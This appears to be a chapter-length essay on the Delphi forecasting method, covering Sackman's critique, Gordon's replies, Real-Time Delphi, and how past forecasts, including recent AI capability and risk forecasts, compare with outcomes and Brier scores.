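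Delphi's supporters most often cited a result from Campbell's 1966 study of economic forecasts. Campbell randomly assigned graduate students to Delphi groups or discussion groups and had them forecast 16 economic indicators. By Dalkey's count, Delphi was more accurate on 13 and discussion on two. Sackman called this a comparison with a straw man. The discussion groups had no leaders, and Campbell gave them a fixed time for each indicator and made members state their estimates openly. Sackman thought that even an elected chairman might have changed the outcome substantially. He also complained that Campbell had not checked whether extending existing trends would have done as well.

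Dalkey, however, described the same groups as free to talk and to use whatever methods they liked. Sackman's account is more detailed, and if it is right, Campbell showed only that Delphi beats a badly run meeting. That is still useful, because many meetings are badly run. A further exercise at the end of the study also favoured Delphi. When the two Delphi groups finally met to discuss a few of the indicators, their forecasts got worse in seven cases out of nine, while those of the groups that had been meeting all along improved in six out of nine.

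Sackman countered Campbell's study with Farquhar's 1970 study, in which groups estimated the staff needed for a complex piece of software. Face-to-face groups consistently did much better than Delphi groups. Sackman examined the design of Farquhar's study far less closely than Campbell's. The result is plausible for such a task, because colleagues can break a software project into parts and correct one another's assumptions about each. A forecast of next quarter's prices seems harder to break down this way.

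Later reviewers also disagreed. Woudenberg, whose 1991 review Gordon quotes in his handbook chapter, concluded that the main claim made for Delphi, that it removes the harmful effects of unstructured discussion, "cannot be substantiated". He found Delphi no more accurate than other methods and attributed its consensus to pressure on people with extreme opinions. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi: A Reevaluation of Research and Theory*, warned against dismissing the method on the basis of laboratory studies, because typical experiments differed from Delphi as its inventors conceived it and did not control for things such as how much the panelists knew.

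Rowe, Wright and Bolger's own criticism was of the feedback. A group can do worse than it should because of how its members interact, for example when a loud person dominates, but it can also do better because they combine what they know. They concluded that Delphi slightly reduces the harm from interaction, but that the limited feedback in most applications rules out the benefit. If so, organisers should give panelists more to think about than a median.

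*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) counted the results of the experiments that had compared Delphi with other methods.

| Compared with | Delphi better | Tie | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging answers from people who do not interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 2 | 1 |

This count is the best general evidence that Delphi does some good, although it gives a narrow win in a small study as much weight as a decisive one in a large study. The comparison with averaging matters most for Sackman's charge, because Delphi would be unlikely to win so often if feedback only produced conformity. However, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group. The benefit may come from having a procedure at all, and an organiser who already runs meetings well has little reason to switch.

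### Gordon's reply

Gordon conceded much of the complaint about pressure. He wrote that Delphi does make people with extreme opinions work harder, and that those who don't hold their opinions strongly may switch rather than write out their reasons. But he said people with strong opinions will explain them. Delphi's original aim was consensus, because RAND's researchers believed that experts who agree are more likely to be right. Gordon noted that Dalkey's tests had found only weak support for this. Many investigators now cared less about consensus, and Gordon thought a clear statement of why experts disagreed was useful in itself.

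This is a good reason to run a Delphi if nobody intends to use the final range as a measure of certainty. But the pressure to switch remains, and it also affects which disagreements get written down. If people with weakly held views switch to avoid the extra work, the written disagreements come from the most confident panelists, who may not be the best informed. Someone with a good argument but only modest confidence in it may never write it down. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking everyone for reasons, including people near the median, and by publishing the first-round answers next to the final ones.

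### Delphi without rounds

Gordon estimates that a single round can easily take three weeks and a three-round study three or four months. To save time, he and Pease later removed the rounds. *RT Delphi* (Gordon and Pease, 2006) describes the new method and illustrates it with a study that set priorities among strategies against terrorism by a lone individual.

In Real-Time Delphi, experts answer a questionnaire on a website. When an expert submits an answer, the computer recalculates the group's average or median and shows the result. The expert is also asked to give reasons for the answer and can see everyone else's. The expert can revise the answer at once, or return a minute or a week later and see it next to the latest group result and any new reasons. Experts can keep revising their answers until the organisers close the study.

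The computer can also show how many answers fall into each of five equal bands. In Gordon's example, 60 people gave answers between 10 and 100, with an average of about 47. The bands, from lowest to highest, held 14, 18, 13, 13 and 2 answers. Someone who saw only the average might think the group had settled on 47, when it was in fact widely divided. Seeing the bands might make experts less likely to move their answers toward the middle, although they could still copy the average.

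Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023) compared the two versions in a randomised trial, reported in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*. They wanted to choose which outcomes researchers should measure when testing treatments for newborns with a form of brain dysfunction. They assigned 222 parents, health workers and researchers to either Real-Time Delphi or a three-round Delphi. Both groups rated the importance of the same outcomes, 92 by the end, on a nine-point scale.

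In the real-time version, 83% of participants finished, compared with 54% in the version with rounds. These figures overstate the difference, because real-time participants had to reconsider their ratings only once after seeing the group's. The other participants did this in their second round, when 65% of them were still taking part. The two methods put about three-quarters of the outcomes in the same category (include, exclude or undecided). The earlier *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach* (Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues, 2011) found no significant differences in the results, but it compared different surveys with different participants.

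Most people in the real-time group did not change their ratings after seeing the charts, which is some evidence against the claim that experts rush to the median. Among those who did change, people who joined late moved closer to the group's final average. In Quirke and colleagues' model, the first recruit moved about 78% of the distance to that average and the last moved about 100%. Part of this difference may be an artefact, since late arrivals saw an average that was already close to its final value, while early ones responded to an average that later shifted. The participants also saw only charts, without reasons, and were rating importance, for which there is no true answer. The trial therefore shows that Real-Time Delphi is quicker and keeps more of its participants, but it does not show whether the method is more accurate.

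In real-time Delphi, unlike Delphi with rounds, the order in which experts arrive can affect their answers. Steiner (2026), in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, acknowledges that experts using a similar tool, Durvey, respond to slightly different group results depending on when they join. Organisers can set the tool to hide the results until enough people have answered. Whether experts must answer before they see anything matters even more. In Gordon's version, experts see the group result after they submit an answer, so the organiser can record their first opinion. In the version that the research institute IZT describes in *Real-Time Delphi*, everyone can read the others' assessments from the beginning, so the organiser may never find out what the experts thought before they saw the group's view.

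Real-Time Delphi removes the tedious repeat rounds that Sackman thought wore down dissenters. It also addresses his complaint that the organiser controls which arguments the panel sees, because everyone can read all the reasons as their authors wrote them. But his main objection was to showing experts what the group thinks before they give their final answer, and Real-Time Delphi does this sooner and more often.

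### Exchanging views about AI

The AI researchers in Grace's surveys face no pressure to conform, but they also cannot correct one another. Gordon's last project, a Real-Time Delphi on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks), did let respondents compare views. Glenn (2024), the Millennium Project's director, recalls in his tribute *A great gentle Giant has left us* that Gordon, at 93, was still analysing the study "to the end". It was mainly about how to govern such systems, and respondents rated possible rules and institutions, so it did not produce an AI timeline that later events could confirm or refute.

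The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, encouraged much more argument. In it, 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, estimated the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes. They forecast alone at first and then in teams, exchanging written arguments over several months, and the organisers offered money for persuading others. Few people changed their minds. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

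Sherif's subjects came to agree within a few sessions on how far a stationary light seemed to move, but these forecasters argued for months and their estimates still differed by a factor of almost eight. Feedback evidently does not force people to agree when they have firm views and a reason to defend them. Resisting the group does not prove good judgment, though, and the participants could not settle by argument which estimate was more accurate.

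## Checking the forecasts against events

Events can settle a disagreement about a forecast if people can tell whether the predicted event has happened. Sackman thought that for most Delphi forecasts they could not. To check a forecast properly, he wrote, an impartial observer would wait with a calendar and a stopwatch and record when the event occurred. That works for the first moon landing, but not for "widespread use of robot services" or "automated rapid transit", two items from the 1964 automation panel, because the observer could not tell when they had occurred.

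Sackman said that even asking how accurate Delphi is gives it too much credit, because opinions on vague issues are neither true nor false. He was right that the 1964 study's forecast about robot services was too vague to judge, but the study also forecast the size of the world's population and a crewed landing on Mars, which anyone can check.

### Opinion tested by opinion

Some investigators dealt with the vagueness of the forecasts by asking experts, years later, whether the forecasts had come true. Martino announced such a comparison in 1972. Sackman called it "bootstrap validation", because a second poll can show whether experts' views are stable but not whether the first poll was accurate.

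That is too sweeping, because juries also give opinions about facts, and a panel of outsiders with written criteria and good records could judge a forecast fairly. The risk is greatest when forecasters judge their own work. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling (1977) asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi to review their predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. People reviewing their own forecasts have a motive to be lenient, so this verdict is more credible than a favourable one would have been.

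Sackman also found a forecast that could be checked without judges. In a Delphi study that Helmer published in 1952, seven panelists forecast that year's presidential election, and after four rounds they converged on Stevenson. Eisenhower won easily. The question was clear, so vagueness doesn't explain the error. But a method that picks the winner in 70% of elections still gets three in ten wrong. One election shows that a panel can converge on a wrong answer, but Sackman needed to show that panels usually do.

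### Two panels can share a mistake

Reliability is easier to measure than accuracy because researchers don't have to wait for the event. For instance, allowing for the errors of both of McLoughlin's panels gives a margin of about five years either way, rather than Sackman's seven.

Even if two panels' median dates differed by only one year, that would not show that the dates were right. Suppose the true date is T, and the panels share an error b, perhaps because they read the same journals and have the same hopes. Each panel also makes an error of its own, e₁ or e₂. Their medians are then T + b + e₁ and T + b + e₂, which differ by e₁ − e₂. The shared error cancels out, so comparing the panels cannot reveal it. For example, two panels that both expected fusion power in about 1986 would have looked very reliable despite being wrong.

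Sackman argued that low reliability puts a ceiling on accuracy, because he held that a test cannot correlate more highly with an outside fact than with itself. In the standard theory of test scores, low reliability does limit accuracy, but the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, which is higher than the one Sackman described. Dalkey's 1969 experiments usually gave reliabilities between .4 and .6, so the ceiling would be between about .63 and .77.

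### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

In his handbook chapter, Gordon looked back at the 1964 study and listed thirteen forecasts that were "on target", including desalination, organ transplants, automated translation and X-ray lasers. He also listed five "big misses": fusion power, general immunisation against disease, limited weather control, a crewed landing on Mars, and a world population below six billion in 2000. He called this a cursory review. He also mentioned a 1970 review by Amant, which came before most of the forecast dates.

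RAND published a similar retrospective, Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020). It credits the panels with correctly predicting artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translators, but faults them on population. The panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, and there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. Bauman also attributes the prediction of gravity control to a single panelist, but its median date was no later than 2100, so at least half of those who answered gave it an even chance by then.

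Gordon's tally of thirteen hits and five misses covers only the forecasts he chose to list. Gordon and Helmer charted 31 scientific breakthroughs in order of median date, and the nineteenth had a median of 2000. All thirteen hits and three of the misses come from those first nineteen. Gordon left out the other three of those nineteen, which were a reformed physical theory that would clear up the confusion in relativity and quantum mechanics, profitable mining of the ocean floor, and a tenfold increase in the share of psychotic patients whom drugs or physical treatment could help. Physicists had certainly not produced such a theory by 2000.

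Some of the hits were also easy. The contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960, four years before the report appeared. The 1964 panel predicted "reliable weather forecasts", with a median date of 1975, but Gordon's list has "more reliable" forecasts, a wording that any improvement would satisfy.

The larger problem is that both reviews assess only whether an event happened, not whether it happened near the forecast date. The panel expected automated translators in the early 1970s. The US Air Force was using a translation program by 1970, but fluent translation took until the 2010s. The forecast was nearly perfect if any program in practical use counts as a translator, but about forty years early if the translation must be fluent.

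The next table scores three items by date.

| 1964 forecast | Median (interquartile range) | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying genes to control some hereditary defects is feasible | 2000 (1990–2010) | French doctors reported successful gene therapy for an immune disorder in 2000 | None |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion plant sells electricity yet | At least 40 years early |
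| A machine that can answer printed IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984–2000) | No machine could take such tests in general, diagrams included, before the 2020s | At least 30 years early |

The exact year for the IQ machine depends on the test, because few standard tests measure scores above 150 well. But no test would put the date near 1990, even on the easier version of the question that the panel ended up answering.

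These medians were the dates by which the panels gave each event an even chance of happening, so a well-calibrated panel should have seen about half of its events happen by then. Several of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the median. At that ratio, the panels would have been 90% confident of fusion power by about 2004 and of the IQ machine by about 2011, but neither had arrived by those dates. Neither these two hand-picked failures nor a list of hits without dates can prove whether the panels were well calibrated.

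Simple extrapolation would have predicted the 1984 world population more accurately than the panel did. The panel's median forecast was 4.3 billion, and the true figure was about 4.8 billion. Starting from the 1963 population of 3.1 billion and adding 2% a year, roughly the growth rate at the time, gives 4.7 billion. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that extrapolation gave higher numbers than their panel did, and they asked whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two of examining its reasons.

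### Gordon's concession and the batting average

Gordon wrote that Delphi is "no more accurate, probably, than any expert, single or composite". He recommended it instead for working out such things as whether a crewed mission to Mars is possible or which events could change population growth. He said no better way exists to collect and combine opinions on such matters. He quoted Rowe and Wright in support, but their comparison of Delphi with other structured methods gives no clear reason to prefer it.

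Gordon was still interested in accuracy, and his idea of a "batting average" for each expert would have rewarded it. He also wondered whether prizes would help, as they seemed to in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Delphi panelists might receive money, a donation to a favourite charity, or public credit for a good forecast, which would mean giving up some anonymity. He thought rewards might also bring people back to a Real-Time Delphi more often. They are harder to arrange for a forecast about 2050, because the panelist may die before it can be checked.

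A forecaster can keep a perfect batting average by predicting only near-certainties, and the measure can't handle a forecast of 30%, which is neither correct nor incorrect when the event happens. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score instead, which is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a fully confident forecast that was wrong. Comparing forecasters' scores is fair only if they answered the same questions.

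### AI forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the participants underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
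|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Moving the forecasts for every technology earlier, or all of them later, would therefore not have corrected both mistakes.

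Superforecasters earn that name through their past accuracy, so the tournament also partly tests Gordon's idea of a batting average for forecasters. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all the questions, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. A good record on other subjects evidently did not help much with AI. Gordon had suggested keeping a separate average for each subject, which seems wise, but few people have a long record of forecasting AI.

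Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, on which such rules do well. Sackman had cited a similar result from 1965, when Zarnowitz found that experts' forecasts of US national output missed by $10 billion on average, while repeating the previous year's increase missed by $12 billion.

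The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, although it still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Gordon's concession was therefore probably too modest in one respect, since a group's median can be noticeably more accurate than a single expert's forecast.

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people about the year ahead. Many were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Sackman would have expected such a group to exaggerate. Its median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The median forecast was too high for one programming test (88% against 80.9%)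 and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). The group's largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies at the end of 2025, which it forecast at $16 billion and which was actually $30.4 billion.

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category, which shows that even a precisely worded question can fail if the company being forecast also controls the rating system.

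### What a single outcome can show

The Olympiad forecast shows how little one result says about calibration. The table gives the Brier score for three forecasts, depending on the outcome.

| Forecast | If AI reaches gold | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Someone who knows nothing, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

AI did reach gold, so the forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% has the best score on this question. But an event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 tries. Over 43 such questions with one surprise, a forecaster who always said 2.3% would have an average Brier score of 0.023, compared with 0.25 for one who always said 50% (lower is better). A single surprise cannot show whether the superforecasters were badly calibrated or this was the rare case. It does favour the domain experts, who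 gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability.

The four AI results together are stronger evidence, though weaker than they look. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But they all depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would be wrong on all four.

A proper test of calibration needs many questions on different subjects. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which EconoTimes describes in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, used about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. No Delphi panel has nearly as many forecasts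 to check. The platforms' questions also resolve within hours to years, whereas the 1964 panels looked up to fifty years ahead.

Long deadlines can mislead in another way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the figure for 2030 as 20%. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

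For the same event, the 2040 forecast scores a respectable 0.16 and the 2030 forecast a poor 0.64, so the 2040 score alone hides how early the event came. Scoring such questions now is also biased, because a question with a 2040 deadline can resolve in 2026 only if the event happens. Forecasters will look too cautious until the scores also include events that didn't happen by their deadlines.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

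Near-term forecasts can be checked as new measurements come in. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast a measure from the research group METR. It tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The experts also gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate on those tasks may have been below 80%, but the 2030 forecast already looks too late.

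The same wave included a date for artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job better than a professional in the top tenth, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date was 2050. That date assumes the event happens before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at only 80%. The date by which the overall chance reaches 50% is therefore later, between 2050 and 2065.

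The event being forecast is that more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Sackman objected to something close to this, although here the judges have a written definition to apply. The 2022 tournament had relied on a single judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave 9%. It is also easy to misreport a forecast of what panelists will say as a forecast of what will happen. After readers found an error of this kind, the institute revised both its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

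In Grace's surveys, the pooled date for machines that outdo people at every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 editions, then dropped from 2060 to 2047 a year later. The date for full automation of labour first moved later and then much earlier. The thirteen-year shift suggests that recent progress had surprised people in the field, but it doesn't measure forecasting error. Neither event has happened, the respondents changed, and the dates for the two events are still much more than thirteen years apart.

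Past accuracy does not yet show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the persuasion tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved by then was almost unrelated to the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to score. The panel's ninth wave, presented in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered the chance that AI would directly kill more than a tenth of humanity. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts gave a catastrophe of this kind a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance of happening by 2050. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, the experts will score 0.000009, and someone who said 3% will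 score 0.0009. Both scores are almost perfect, although one forecast is ten times the other.

The 1964 panel's forecast about war is also hard to check against events. Gordon and Helmer give the panel's median probability of another major war within 25 years as 25% in their summary and 20% later in the report. No such war had occurred by 1989, but if the 25% estimate was right, there was a 75% chance of that outcome.
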